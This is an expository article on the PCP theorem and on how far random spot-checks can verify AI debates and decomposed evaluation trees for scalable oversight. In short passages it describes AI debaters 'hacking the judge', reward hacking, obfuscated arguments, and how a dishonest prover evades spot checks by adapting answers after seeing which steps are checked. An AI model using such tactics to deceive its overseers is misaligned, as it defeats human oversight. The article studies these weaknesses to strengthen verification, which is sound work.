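# Probabilistically Checkable Proofs and the Spot-Checking of Debates and Evaluation Trees

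## What is decomposed evaluation, and what can a random check of it show?

Decomposed evaluation is a way of judging a question that is too long or too hard for one person. Someone splits the question into smaller ones, people or machines answer those, and a person or a fixed rule combines the answers into a verdict on the original question. Researchers in AI safety study it as part of scalable oversight, the problem of how a weaker overseer can reliably judge the work of a stronger system. Splitting makes each judgment easier but doesn't reduce the number of judgments, so an evaluation with ten thousand small steps still has ten thousand steps to check.

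A natural way to save effort is to check a few steps at random. The PCP theorem, a result in theoretical computer science, gives this idea some support. According to the theorem, a mathematical proof can be written so that someone who reads only a few random bits will probably notice an error anywhere in it. It is much less clear whether anything similar holds for a long debate between AI systems, or for a tree of small evaluations that rest on human judgment.

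The shortage of readers is real. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, consider a language model that drafts legal contracts. Every passage has to be right, since misplaced commas in such documents have cost companies and governments millions of dollars, and only human judgment can settle whether a passage is right. But having experts read a whole contract for each training example would be too expensive. Mathematics now has a similar problem. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an AI model in one day, and DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, predicted that people would not have enough attention to sort signal from noise. Their paper is a polemic, but its point about attention still holds. In mathematics, a computer can at least check every line of a fully formal proof. For much other work, as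 Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) note in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, the task itself is vague or subjective, and a human has to do the verifying.

### Debate and amplification

Two proposals from 2018 shape most of the work on this problem. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a zero-sum game between two AI systems. Each system answers the same question, then they take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge sees a single line of argument, made up of the points each side chose as its best, rather than a full list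 of the merits of Alaska and Bali.

The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie in this game. Irving and his co-authors treat this as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting. A known danger is the obfuscated argument, a long false argument whose flaw neither the judge nor the honest debater can locate. Researchers have begun to use debates in training. For example, the 2026 paper *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tests whether hearing a critic helps a weak judge label a stronger model's answers.

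The other proposal, amplification, comes from *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018). It is meant for tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. A human takes a question, thinks of sub-questions that would help, gives each one to a copy of the current AI system, and combines their answers into an answer to the original question. Developers then train the system to give that answer directly. In each new round, the improved system assists the human, who can then tackle somewhat harder questions. If the process works, the final system approximates what a huge team of copies of the human would have answered.

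Christiano and his co-authors tested the training method on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, with a hand-written program in place of the human. The method learned to solve them almost as quickly as a system trained on the correct answers. They say the results don't show whether people can split up interesting real questions, and this is still the approach's weak point. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that experts will disagree about some of the pieces, and that splitting helps only if each piece is easier to judge than the whole.

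The questions and answers of an amplification, written out in full, form an evaluation tree. Each node is a question, and its answer comes from the answers to the sub-questions directly beneath it, called its children. A debate follows a single path down such a tree, while amplification in principle visits every node.

### From a false answer to a bad step

Irving and his co-authors illustrate the path with a count of prime numbers. In a small version of their example, the root question is how many primes there are below 8. The tree splits the range into halves, then pairs, then single numbers, which gives 15 nodes. The correct answer is 4 (2, 3, 5 and 7). Suppose the tree's author mistakenly counts 1 as a prime.

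| Question | True answer | Recorded answer | Does the step pass a check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primes from 0 to 7 (root) | 4 | 5 | Yes: 3 + 2 = 5 |
| Primes from 0 to 3 | 2 | 3 | Yes: 1 + 2 = 3 |
| Primes from 4 to 7 | 2 | 2 | Yes: 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Primes from 0 to 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes: 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Is 1 prime? | No | Yes | No |
| The ten other nodes | – | All true | Yes |

Four of the recorded answers are false, but only one step is bad. A step is either deriving a parent's answer from its children's recorded answers or, at the bottom of the tree, answering a question directly. A checker would find no error at 14 of the 15 nodes. At the root, for example, the checker sees that 3 and 2 make 5.

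If the root is false, at least one step must be bad, which can be shown by induction. Suppose that no step is bad. Then every answer at the bottom is true. Whenever a node's children all have true answers, the node's own answer is also true, because the step from them is good. Applying this level by level up the tree shows that the root is true. In the debate version, Bob works down from the root instead. If a total is false, either the addition is wrong or one of the two halves is false. Bob points to the false half, and the argument repeats until it reaches a bad addition or a single number, which the judge can test.

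The induction assumes that the rule for combining answers returns the right answer to a question when given right answers to its sub-questions. Li and colleagues build this assumption into their definition of the rule. It holds trivially for addition. But someone judging whether a contract protects the buyer could answer every sub-question correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion because the sub-questions left out a clause. The choice of split therefore also needs checking, and their rule may reject a split if a human cannot easily confirm that it is valid.

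The argument establishes only that there is at least one bad step. A tree over a billion numbers could have a false root because of one mistake at the bottom, even if every addition above it is correct. A bad step does not guarantee a false root either. If the author had also denied that 7 is prime, the two mistakes would have cancelled and the total would have been correct.

### Provers, verifiers and oracles

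Complexity theory, the study of how much time, memory or communication a problem requires, has terms for describing this situation. The UK's AI Security Institute explains in *Computational Complexity Theory* that it funds work in the field to find out when oversight schemes reward the right behaviour, when they are provably impossible, and how large their errors can get.

The prover is the powerful, untrusted party that argues for a claim, and the verifier is the weaker, trusted party that checks it. In *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026), the prover is an AI model and the verifier is a human. An interactive proof is an exchange between them that ends in acceptance or rejection, and a debate's transcript is its full written record. A useful scheme has two properties, completeness and soundness. Completeness means that an honest prover can get a true claim accepted, either always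 or with a stated high probability. Soundness means that, whatever the prover does, the verifier accepts a false claim with at most a stated probability, called the soundness error. Both properties describe the procedure, and the chance that an accepted claim is true also depends on how often provers make false claims. A soundness error of 5% therefore does not mean that an accepted claim has a 95% chance of being true.

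Complexity theorists count a procedure as efficient if it runs in polynomial time, that is, if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the input. Two classes of problems come up constantly:

- NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a written solution that a verifier can check in polynomial time.
- PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

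A judge who checks a proposed answer can settle problems in NP. Irving and colleagues proved that the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE by judging a debate between perfect players. They offer this as an analogy, since real judges are not algorithms and real debaters are imperfect.

Human judgment enters the theory as an oracle, which answers questions in one step and whose workings nobody can inspect. NP with an oracle is defined like NP, except that the verifier may also question the oracle while checking the solution. A query is either one look by the verifier at one place in a proof or transcript, or one question to an oracle. In the doubly-efficient debate of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a debater "queries" human judgment by predicting what a person would say, which takes no human time. When the verifier queries it, an actual person has to answer, so the number of verifier queries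 to the oracle measures the human labour required. Another measure is the number of places in the transcript that the judge must read, which *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) uses.

### Estimating, deterring, certifying

People use random checks for at least three purposes, and it is easy to take an argument that works for one purpose and wrongly apply it to another.

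A random sample can estimate an average error rate. Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) gives error rates for mathematics papers on the preprint server arXiv. A search for counterexamples found a central claim that needed reworking in 5.95% of 656 papers from before August 2026, and in 1.46% of 137 papers from August and September. If the 656 papers were a random sample, the 5.95% figure would be accurate to within about two percentage points, and this margin would be almost the same whether the sample came from ten thousand papers or a million. Such an average is useful to an editor deciding how much refereeing to pay for, but of little use to a mathematician who wants to build on one particular theorem.

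Random checks can also deter careless or dishonest work, as tax audits do. Let G be what a worker gains from a bad step that escapes notice, L the penalty if a checker catches it, and p the probability of catching it. On average cheating loses when

pL > (1 − p)G, or equivalently p > G/(G + L).

Someone who falsifies one step in 10,000, when the checker will look at 300 of them, runs a 3% risk of being caught. To deter this, the penalty has to exceed about 32 times the gain. This can save the checker a great deal of work, but it only works if the worker knows the odds and cares about them, and it does nothing about honest mistakes. The checker must also be able to recognise a bad step, which is a serious condition for AI systems. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) finds that debate reduces the exploitation of flaws in the reward, but still treats "hacking the judge"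 as the default outcome of debate training unless designers restrict the players.

Certification aims to establish that a particular contract is safe to sign or that a particular proof is correct, so a low average error rate is not enough. OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts the day after posting them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A single sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and, with it, a construction on which two others depended. Only 0.4% of the manuscripts were withdrawn, but that low rate would not help anyone who meant to rely on one of those three. Estimation and deterrence work with ordinary statistics and incentives. Only certification needs something like the PCP theorem, because the whole result can depend on an error that may occur only once.

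### How many checks it takes

Suppose a transcript has 10,000 steps, exactly one of them bad, and the verifier checks steps at random without checking any step twice. Suppose also that the prover fixed the transcript before the verifier chose which steps to check, and that the verifier always recognises a bad step when it sees one. After m checks, the chance that the verifier has found the bad step is m/10,000. For a 95% chance, it must check 9,500 steps, only 5% fewer than checking them all. In a transcript of a million steps, it must check 950,000.

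Now let 1% of the steps be bad. Each random check misses with probability 0.99, and m independent checks all miss with probability 0.99^m. The verifier needs this to be at most 0.05:

m ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(0.99) ≈ 298.07,

so 299 checks are enough. The length of the transcript does not appear in the formula. The same 299 checks do for ten thousand steps or for ten billion, and never drawing the same step twice can only improve the odds. As a rule of thumb, if a fraction δ of the steps is bad, about 3/δ checks give a 95% chance of finding one.

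The number of checks needed falls quickly as the number of bad steps rises. In a transcript of 10,000 steps, it drops from 9,500 for one bad step to about 2,600 for ten and roughly 300 for a hundred. But a prover who wants a false claim to pass has no reason to include a hundred bad steps if one is enough. A verifier who checks 299 random steps will miss that one bad step and accept the false claim 97% of the time. Reducing this soundness error to 5% by repeating the procedure with fresh samples of 299 takes 99 rounds, or 29,601 checks, almost three times the length of the transcript.

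Human error makes these numbers worse in two ways. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes how often a check lets a false claim through from how often the human carries out the check wrongly. Suppose a judge overlooks one bad step in five. If 1% of steps are bad, 373 checks make up for these oversights, provided they are independent. If only one step is bad, the judge would have to go over the same steps again, because even a complete reading catches the error only 80% of the time. A judge may also object to steps that are fine. One who does so once in a hundred will raise at least one false alarm in 299 checks about 95% of the time, and if any objection is enough for rejection, nearly every true claim will be rejected. The check would then be sound but no longer complete, and the verifier would need second opinions on each objection.

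More work can reduce false alarms and oversights, but the difficulty of finding a single error comes from the form of the record. In an ordinary transcript, one mistake occupies one place, however much depends on it. Random checking would take little work if the prover had to write the evaluation in another form, in which any false claim would cause errors in, say, one in a hundred of the places where a verifier might look.

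## How can a few random bits of a proof reveal an error anywhere in it?

For every problem in NP there is a way of writing proofs that spreads errors out in this way. That is the content of the PCP theorem, which five computer scientists proved in 1992. Its usual form is very short:

NP = PCP(log n, 1).

PCP stands for probabilistically checkable proof. In the formula, n is the length of the claim, log n is the number of coins the verifier tosses, and 1 means the number of bits it reads does not grow with n. Both numbers leave out constant factors.

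The notation comes from Arora and Safra (1998), in *Probabilistic Checking of Proofs*. Their verifier is a program that runs in polynomial time. It gets the claim, some random bits (the coin tosses) and access to a proof, which is a long row of bits. From the claim and the coins alone it works out which places in the proof to look at. It then reads the bits there and accepts or rejects. Reading one bit of the proof is one query, and "query" has only that meaning in this section. A problem belongs to PCP(r(n), q(n)) if some verifier tosses at most a constant times r(n) coins, makes at most a constant times q(n) queries, and meets two conditions:

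- If the claim is true, there is a proof that the verifier accepts however the coins fall.
- If the claim is false, the verifier accepts with probability at most 1/2, whatever the proof.

The verifier always accepts a correct proof, which is called completeness. Soundness limits how often it accepts a purported proof of a false statement, here with probability at most 1/2. Running the verifier 20 times with new random choices each time reduces this error to about one in a million. Each run reads the same number of bits whether the proof is a thousand bits long or a billion.

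Each outcome of the coin flips selects one small check on a few bits, so the soundness condition means that at least half of the possible checks fail when the claim is false. Ordinary proofs lack this property, and *Inapproximability of Combinatorial Optimization Problems* gives the standard example. Cook's theorem turns any claim in NP into a long list of small conditions that can all be satisfied only if the claim is true. But even when the claim is false, it is always easy to satisfy all but one of them. The later PCP theorem produces a different list, in which at least a fixed fraction of the conditions go unsatisfied when the claim is false.

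One half of the equation is easy to prove. Wu points out in *PCP (i)*, a set of lecture notes from Penn State, that a verifier with R coins and q queries can look at no more than q·2^R different places. If R is 20 and q is 12, that is about 12.6 million. When R is a constant times log n, the number is polynomial in n, so an ordinary NP verifier can read all those places and try every outcome of the coins. Every problem in PCP(log n, 1) is therefore in NP. The surprising half is the converse, that every problem in NP has proofs of this kind.

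Goldwasser notes in *On the Work of Madhu Sudan* that a prover who has an ordinary proof can convert it into a probabilistically checkable one in polynomial time. She compares the conversion to encoding a message so that the receiver can detect errors in it.

### The route to the theorem

The idea grew out of work on interactive proofs in the 1980s. In 1990 László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund showed that a randomized polynomial-time verifier can check claims whose ordinary proofs are exponentially long, provided it can look up any bit of a suitably written proof. Researchers then tried to scale this result down to proofs of ordinary length.

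In *Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time*, Babai, Fortnow and colleagues (1991) showed how to turn any formal proof into a "transparent" one, which a verifier can check in time polynomial in the logarithm of its length. They had in mind very long proofs, such as that of the four-colour theorem, which depended on a computer calculation, and the classification of the finite simple groups, which took up an estimated 15,000 pages and which probably no single person had checked. They also imagined one reliable PC monitoring "a herd of supercomputers" that ran untrusted software. A verifier this fast doesn't have time to read even the whole theorem and might miss a small change to its wording, so the theorem, too, had to be written in an error-correcting code.

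In the same year, Uriel Feige and four colleagues instead let the verifier read the whole claim and counted only its coin flips and the bits of proof it read. They needed about log n · log log n of each. Arora and Safra reduced this to log n coin flips and log n bits, then lowered the number of bits to roughly the square root of log n. Shortly afterwards, Arora, Lund and colleagues reduced the number of bits to a constant in *Proof Verification and the Hardness of Approximation Problems*.

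Much of the interest in the PCP theorem came from its implication that, for many optimisation problems, even finding a nearly best solution is as hard as solving any problem in NP. Irit Dinur later found a very different proof using gap amplification, but the original algebraic approach shows more clearly why random checks are powerful.

### A table of sums

A weaker version of the theorem, which Wu calls the "baby PCP", has a fairly short proof. Its verifier reads a constant number of bits, as in the full theorem, but the proof it checks is exponentially long.

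Suppose the solution to some problem is a string x of n bits. The prover does not hand over x itself. For every string v of n bits, the prover writes down v·x mod 2. This means adding up the bits of x in the positions where v has a 1, and writing 0 if the total is even and 1 if it is odd. The resulting table is the Hadamard code of x. For strings of three bits it has eight entries:

| v | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
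|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table for x = 101 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Table for x = 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For example, the last entry for 101 is 0 because the sum of all its bits, 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, is even. The full table, read across, is 01011010.

The strings 101 and 100 differ in one bit out of three, but their tables differ in four places out of eight. The tables of any two different strings differ in exactly half of their places, however long the strings are. We can show this by choosing a position where the two strings differ and pairing each v with the one that differs from it only in that position. Switching v from 0 to 1 there changes one string's sum but not the other's, so the tables agree for one v in each pair and disagree for the other.

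### Reading a table that may contain errors

A dishonest prover could write any of the 256 possible eight-bit strings, but only eight of them are tables of sums. The verifier must check whether it has one of those eight without reading the whole table.

Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld found a test that takes three queries. Write f(v) for the entry at v. In a true table of sums,

f(u) + f(v) = f(u + v),

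where all additions are mod 2 and strings are added bit by bit. The verifier picks u and v at random, reads the three entries and checks the equation. This is the linearity test, and a true table always passes it.

Suppose the prover flips the last entry of the table for 101, which gives 01011011. For u = 011 and v = 100, the entries are 1 and 1, so their sum is 0, but the entry at 111 is now 1, so the test fails. It fails for 18 of the 64 possible pairs, or 28%.

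One flipped bit is a large error in a table of eight entries, but a table of a million entries with one flipped bit would fail the test only about three times in a million. The test can therefore establish only that a table is nearly right. In the version Arora and colleagues use, a table that passes with probability greater than 1 − δ, for some δ below 2/9, matches a true table of sums in all but a fraction 2δ of its entries.

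The prover could still cheat by making the few wrong entries exactly the ones the verifier needs. To prevent this, the verifier never reads a needed entry directly. To find the value at a, it picks a random string r, reads the entries at r and a + r, and adds them. In a correct table, the contribution of r appears twice and cancels, so the result is a·x. Because r and a + r are each equally likely to be any position in the table, the prover cannot arrange for the errors to be there. If a fraction ε of the entries is wrong, the result is wrong with probability at most 2ε.

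In the damaged table, the entry at 111 is 1 but should be 0, so reading it directly always gives the wrong answer. Reading it through a random r gives the right answer for six of the eight choices of r.

### One violated equation among 10,000

With a table of sums in hand, the verifier can detect a single mistake among thousands of steps. Take first a very small system of equations, mod 2:

- x₁ + x₂ = 1
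- x₂ + x₃ = 1
- x₁ + x₃ = 1

Each equation requires two of the bits to differ. Three bits cannot all differ from each other, so the system has no solution. The string 101 satisfies the first two equations and violates only x₁ + x₃ = 1.

The verifier tosses a coin for each equation and adds together the equations whose coins come up heads. Suppose these are x₁ + x₂ = 1 and x₁ + x₃ = 1. The two x₁ terms cancel and the right-hand sides add up to 2, which is 0 mod 2, so the sum is x₂ + x₃ = 0. The verifier looks up x₂ + x₃ in the prover's table, at 011, finds a 1, and rejects. If the coins had instead picked x₁ + x₂ = 1 and x₂ + x₃ = 1, the sum would have been x₁ + x₃ = 0, which agrees with the table, and the verifier would have missed the error. The three coins can fall in eight ways, and the verifier rejects in the four that include the violated equation.

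The same happens with 10,000 equations. If only one is violated, the random sum is violated exactly when that equation's coin comes up heads, which has probability 1/2. If several are violated, we can toss the coin for one of them last. Before that toss, the sum so far either holds or is violated. Tails leaves that unchanged and heads reverses it, so the final sum is again violated with probability exactly 1/2.

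Twenty repetitions with fresh coin flips therefore miss the error with probability 1/2²⁰, about one in a million. Individually checking 20 randomly chosen equations would find a single violated one only 0.2% of the time.

The verifier still does a lot of arithmetic, since it adds up about 5,000 equations in each repetition. It has to read the equations anyway because they are part of the claim, but it doesn't have to read the solution. Even with the two-query method of looking up an entry, it reads only 40 bits of the table in 20 repetitions.

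### Equations with products

A computer can quickly find a solution to a system of linear equations or show that there is none, so nobody needs a proof that one exists. But for systems of quadratic equations mod 2, which may contain products such as x₁x₂, deciding whether a solution exists is NP-complete, meaning that any problem in NP can be turned into this one.

Quadratic equations can describe every step of a computation. Suppose a circuit is made of small logical gates, and the output of each gate is an unknown. A gate that outputs 1 only when both its inputs a and b are 1 becomes the equation y = ab. A gate that adds its inputs mod 2 becomes y = a + b. One more equation requires the final output to be 1. A circuit with 10,000 gates then gives 10,001 equations, each covering a single step, much like the check at a node of an evaluation tree. If no input makes the circuit output 1, every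 attempted solution violates at least one equation, and perhaps only one.

The random sum also works for quadratic equations, but to evaluate it the verifier needs sums of products, such as x₁x₂ + x₂x₃. So the prover writes a second table, the product table, which gives the sum of every selection from the n² products xᵢxⱼ. For x = 101 there are nine products, so the product table has 2⁹ = 512 entries. It is the table of sums for the longer string made up of all the products, so the verifier can run the linearity test on it and look up each entry with two queries, as before. Each bit of x is also one of the products, because x₁x₁ = x₁ when x₁ is 0 or 1, so the product table is enough to evaluate any quadratic equation.

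The prover might still base the two tables on different strings, or fill the product table with numbers that are not the products of any string's bits. To catch this, the verifier picks random strings u and v and looks up u·x and v·x in the first table. Multiplying these two sums gives a sum of products, which the verifier compares with the corresponding entry in the product table. If the tables do not match, the comparison fails at least a quarter of the time. The products form an n × n grid of bits. If the prover's grid is wrong, adding up a random selection of its columns leaves an error in some row at least half of the time, and adding up a random selection of rows then reveals that error half of the time.

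A full round of checking consists of these tests:

| Test | Bits read |
|---|---|
| Linearity test on both tables | 6 |
| Comparison of the two tables | 4 |
| Random sum of the equations | 2 |

Arora and colleagues prove that a round catches a false claim with probability at least 1/36. This is much less than 1/2 because the tables may contain some errors, and the analysis has to allow for the worst case. By this bound, 25 rounds (300 bits) bring the soundness error below 1/2, and 491 rounds (5,892 bits) bring it below one in a million. These numbers are the same whether there are 10,000 equations or 10 billion.

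The drawback is the length of the proof. The table of sums has 2ⁿ entries and the product table has 2 to the power n². Together they take 520 bits for three unknowns and more than 10³⁰ bits for ten. For 10,000 unknowns, the number of bits has 30 million digits. No prover could write such a proof, although the verifier could still check it in polynomial time, since it only has to write down the addresses of 12 places per round. But the verifier needs more than n² coin flips to choose those places, and the PCP theorem allows only a constant multiple of log n.

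This construction therefore proves that every problem in NP is in PCP(poly(n), 1), where poly(n) stands for some polynomial in n. *A Theory for Probabilistic Polynomial-Time Reasoning* (2026) notes that the proof of the full PCP theorem also uses the exponentially long proof, to reduce the number of queries.

### Shorter proofs from polynomials

The Hadamard table is so long because it contains every possible sum. Polynomials spread information out in less space. The prover treats the solution as a list of values, finds a polynomial that takes those values, and writes down the polynomial's values at many other points.

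Take the values 1, 0, 1 at the points 0, 1, 2. The polynomial (t − 1)² has these values. Working mod 11, so that there are only eleven numbers, its full table is

1, 0, 1, 4, 9, 5, 3, 3, 5, 9, 4.

For the values 1, 0, 0 the corresponding table is

1, 0, 0, 1, 3, 6, 10, 4, 10, 6, 3.

The two tables agree only in the first two places. They could not have agreed in more, because the difference between two polynomials of degree at most 2 also has degree at most 2, so it has at most two roots unless it is zero everywhere. In general, two different polynomials of degree at most d agree in at most d places. A list of 1,000 values gives a polynomial of degree at most 999, so about 10,000 entries are enough to make the tables for any two different lists disagree in at least roughly 90% of places, whereas the Hadamard code would need 2¹⁰⁰⁰ entries.

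Polynomials also have their own way of exposing a single violation. Suppose a prover has 10,000 numbers and claims that each is 0 or 1. Let A be the polynomial of degree at most 9,999 that takes these numbers as its values at the points 1 to 10,000. The claim is true exactly when A(t)(A(t) − 1) is zero at all 10,000 points. By ordinary algebra, this happens exactly when there is a polynomial Q with

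A(t)(A(t) − 1) = Z(t)Q(t), where Z(t) = (t − 1)(t − 2)···(t − 10,000).

The prover writes out tables for A and Q. The verifier picks one random point r, reads A(r) and Q(r), computes Z(r) itself, and checks the equation at r. Suppose one of the numbers is 7 and the others are fine. At that number's point, the left side is 7 · 6 = 42 while the right side is 0, whatever Q the prover chose. The two sides are therefore different polynomials of degree at most 19,998, so they agree at no more than 19,998 points. If the arithmetic is done modulo a prime just above two million, checking a single random point exposes the error more than 99% of the time.

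This assumes that the prover's tables contain the values of low-degree polynomials, and the verifier has to test that assumption. The test is difficult with one variable because any 10,000 values fit some polynomial of degree at most 9,999, so a verifier looking only at the table for A could read 10,000 places without finding a contradiction. Using several variables solves the problem by keeping the degree low. Babai and colleagues arrange the data in a grid with several dimensions and use a polynomial with one variable for each dimension, called the low-degree extension of the data.

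A million bits, for example, fit into a cube with 100 points along each side. There is a polynomial in three variables that takes these bits as its values on the cube, with degree at most 99 in each variable and so at most 297 in total. The prover writes out its values at all points whose coordinates lie between 0 and 2,998, working modulo the prime 2,999. To see how much two such tables must differ, one needs a version of the rule about roots for several variables:

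*Schwartz–Zippel lemma.* Let P be a nonzero polynomial of total degree d in m variables over a finite field F. Then P is zero on at most a fraction d/|F| of the points of Fᵐ.

Here a field is a set of numbers in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide, such as the numbers modulo a prime, and |F| is its size. If two sets of a million bits differ anywhere, the difference of their polynomials is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most 297. By the lemma, it is zero in at most 297/2,999 of all places, so the two tables differ in more than 90% of them. Each table has about 27 billion entries, which is far more than a million but far fewer than 2 to the power of a million.

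For the full theorem the dimensions of the grid have to grow with the data. The usual choice is a grid with about log n points along each side and log n / log log n dimensions. It has room for n values because

(log n)^(log n / log log n) = 2^(log n) = n,

with logarithms to base 2. If the size of the field is a fixed power of log n, the same calculation shows that the length of the table is a fixed power of n. The proof is now of polynomial length, and a multiple of log n coins is enough to choose a place in it.

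### Getting back to a constant number of bits

The verifier tests whether such a table has low degree by checking it along straight lines. Along any line, a polynomial of degree d in several variables becomes a one-variable polynomial of degree at most d. *A Simple Algebraic Proof of the PCP Theorem* (Amireddy, Behera and colleagues, 2026) describes a standard form of the test. The prover adds another table that lists the one-variable polynomial for every line. The verifier picks a random line and a random point on it, and compares the line's polynomial with the main table at that point. If the main table is far from every low-degree polynomial, this comparison fails with at least some fixed probability, whatever the prover wrote in the table of lines.

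The verifier now looks at only a few places in the proof, but it still reads too many bits there, because the theorem allows only a constant number. In the cube example, the polynomial for one line has 298 coefficients, and in general the number of coefficients is a power of log n.

Arora and Safra found a way around this that they applied repeatedly. The prover encodes each long entry again and adds a short proof that the entries would have passed the check. The verifier checks that short proof at random instead of reading the entries. (Later authors call suitable inner proofs "proofs of proximity".) In the construction of Arora and colleagues, one application reduces the length of the entries from a power of log n to a power of log log n. The Hadamard proof can then be used, because although it is exponentially long, the strings it has to encode are now so short that the result is still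 small compared with n. Its verifier reads only a constant number of single bits, so the verifier of the whole proof does too.

This nesting of proofs within proofs made the theorem notoriously hard to teach. Amireddy and colleagues largely removed it by encoding the line polynomials in a new way that a verifier can test with a constant number of queries. Their proof therefore needs only repeated encoding, not nested verifiers. Their programs for the honest prover and the verifier each take up about a page. There is also a Python implementation and a formal version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

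Researchers have also made the proofs much shorter. Babai and colleagues kept the length of a transparent proof to n^(1+ε) for any fixed ε above zero, but their verifier read more than a constant number of bits. By 2007, researchers had constant-query proofs of length n times a power of log n. *Constant-Query PCPs of length O(n log n)* (Gay and Jeronimo, 30 November 2026) reduced this to a constant times n log n, where n counts the gates and wires of a circuit. Gay and Jeronimo too had to deal with an equation that fails at a single place, which random sampling would probably miss. They make the prover supply extra strings, chosen so that one wrong value forces errors in a constant fraction of places. The remaining factor of log n comes from describing how the wires connect the gates, and whether it can be removed is an open problem.

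## Which conditions does the theorem rest on?

The formula NP = PCP(log n, 1) hides most of what makes the random checks work. The constructions behind it meet six conditions:

1. Both sides know in full the rule that every step has to follow.
2. The prover fixes the proof before the verifier makes its random choices.
3. The prover writes the proof in a code in which different texts differ widely, and the verifier can test locally whether a text belongs to the code.
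4. One wrong step makes a constant fraction of the local checks fail.
5. The verifier carries out each local check without error.
6. An honest prover can afford to write the encoded proof.

If any one of them is missing, a prover with a false claim has an opening.

### A known rule and a fixed text

As Goldwasser describes it, the proof of the theorem transforms both an ordinary proof and the program that would check that proof from beginning to end. The verifier has to know the whole program, because it supplies the equations that the random checks combine. Suppose instead that some steps depend on a table with a million entries, which the verifier can consult only one entry at a time. A cheating prover could change a single entry in its favour and write a perfectly encoded proof in which every step follows the altered table. The verifier would notice only if it looked up the changed entry,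 and it has no way of knowing which one that is. The same problem arises when steps depend on human judgment, because nobody can write it out in full.

The rule also has to cover the connections between steps. Gay and Jeronimo point out that a computation is more than a collection of valid gates. A prover could fill in every gate correctly but record a 1 where a wire leaves one gate and a 0 where it enters the next. In an evaluation tree, a prover could do the same by misquoting a child's answer at its parent.

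The prover has to fix the proof before the verifier chooses what to check. Suppose the prover claims to have coloured 10,001 points in a ring red or blue so that neighbours always differ, which is impossible with an odd number of points. The verifier picks a random pair of neighbours and looks at their colours. If the prover had to write down all the colours beforehand, at least one pair of neighbours will have the same colour. But a prover that can wait until it knows which pair the verifier picked can answer "red" and "blue" every time and pass any number of checks.

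The definition of soundness assumes that the proof is fixed before the verifier tosses its coins. *Robust PCPs of Proximity, Shorter PCPs and Applications to Coding* (Ben-Sasson, Goldreich and colleagues, 2005) states the bound s on the verifier's error separately for each proof, so only the coins are random. If the prover prepares K proofs in advance and chooses among them after seeing the coins, the error is still less than Ks, because each proof is accepted on less than a fraction s of the coin outcomes. With a soundness error of one in a million, a choice among a thousand proofs raises the error to at most one in a thousand. But if the verifier reuses the same coins for the next proof, soundness may be lost entirely, since the prover then knows which places will be checked.

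### A code that the verifier can test

Simple repetition doesn't make a bad step easier to find by spot-checking. If a prover copies each of 10,000 steps a hundred times, one bad step fills 100 places out of a million, which is still one in 10,000. Anshu, Golowich and colleagues (2026) face the same problem in *Classical Adversarial Fault-Tolerance and PCPs*, which studies circuits that have to keep working while an adversary corrupts some of their bits. If the designer protects each bit by copying it, the adversary can destroy all the copies of one bit by corrupting a tiny fraction of the circuit. They therefore encode all the bits jointly, so that no single bit depends on a small set of places.

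A good code is still useless if the verifier doesn't test whether the prover has used it. Recall the check

A(t)(A(t) − 1) = Z(t)Q(t),

by which a verifier can confirm at one random point that 10,000 numbers are all 0 or 1. Suppose that one of the numbers is 7. The prover writes an honest table for A, but fills in the table for Q by division, entering A(r)(A(r) − 1)/Z(r) wherever Z(r) is not zero. The equation now holds at every point except the one that belongs to the 7. A random point exposes the false claim about once in two million tries, whereas it did so more than 99% of the time when Q had to be a polynomial of low degree.

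Codes that allow such a test are called locally testable. The test always accepts a text that belongs to the code, and it rejects any other text with a probability proportional to its distance from the code. Many earlier PCP constructions also use the ability to recover a single entry from a damaged text. Anshu and colleagues built PCPs from locally testable codes without using this property. Their verifier reads more than a constant number of bits, but only a power of log n.

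A proof can pass the test for the code and still be wrong. A prover can take a colouring of the ring with a single clash and encode it perfectly. The text then belongs to the code, and still only one of the 10,001 constraints on the colours fails. Gay and Jeronimo treat this as a separate obstacle that local testability alone does not remove.

### Dinur's gap amplification

The gap is the smallest fraction of local checks that must fail when the claim is false. For the ring it is 1/10,001, because alternating the colours around the ring produces only one clash. *The PCP Theorem by Gap Amplification* (Dinur, 2007) starts from such a small gap and widens it step by step.

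The proof uses networks of constraints. Each point in the network takes a value from a small set, and each link constrains the values at its two ends. If no assignment satisfies all m constraints, every assignment violates at least one, so the gap, the smallest fraction of constraints an assignment can violate, is at least 1/m. A ring is an easy case, but deciding whether an arbitrary network has a valid colouring with three colours is NP-complete, so every problem in NP can be put in this form.

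One round of amplification consists of three operations.

*Preprocessing* turns the network into an expander, a network with few links at each point but in which a random walk spreads quickly to every part. Dinur adds links whose constraints always hold. The share of failing constraints drops, but only by a constant factor.

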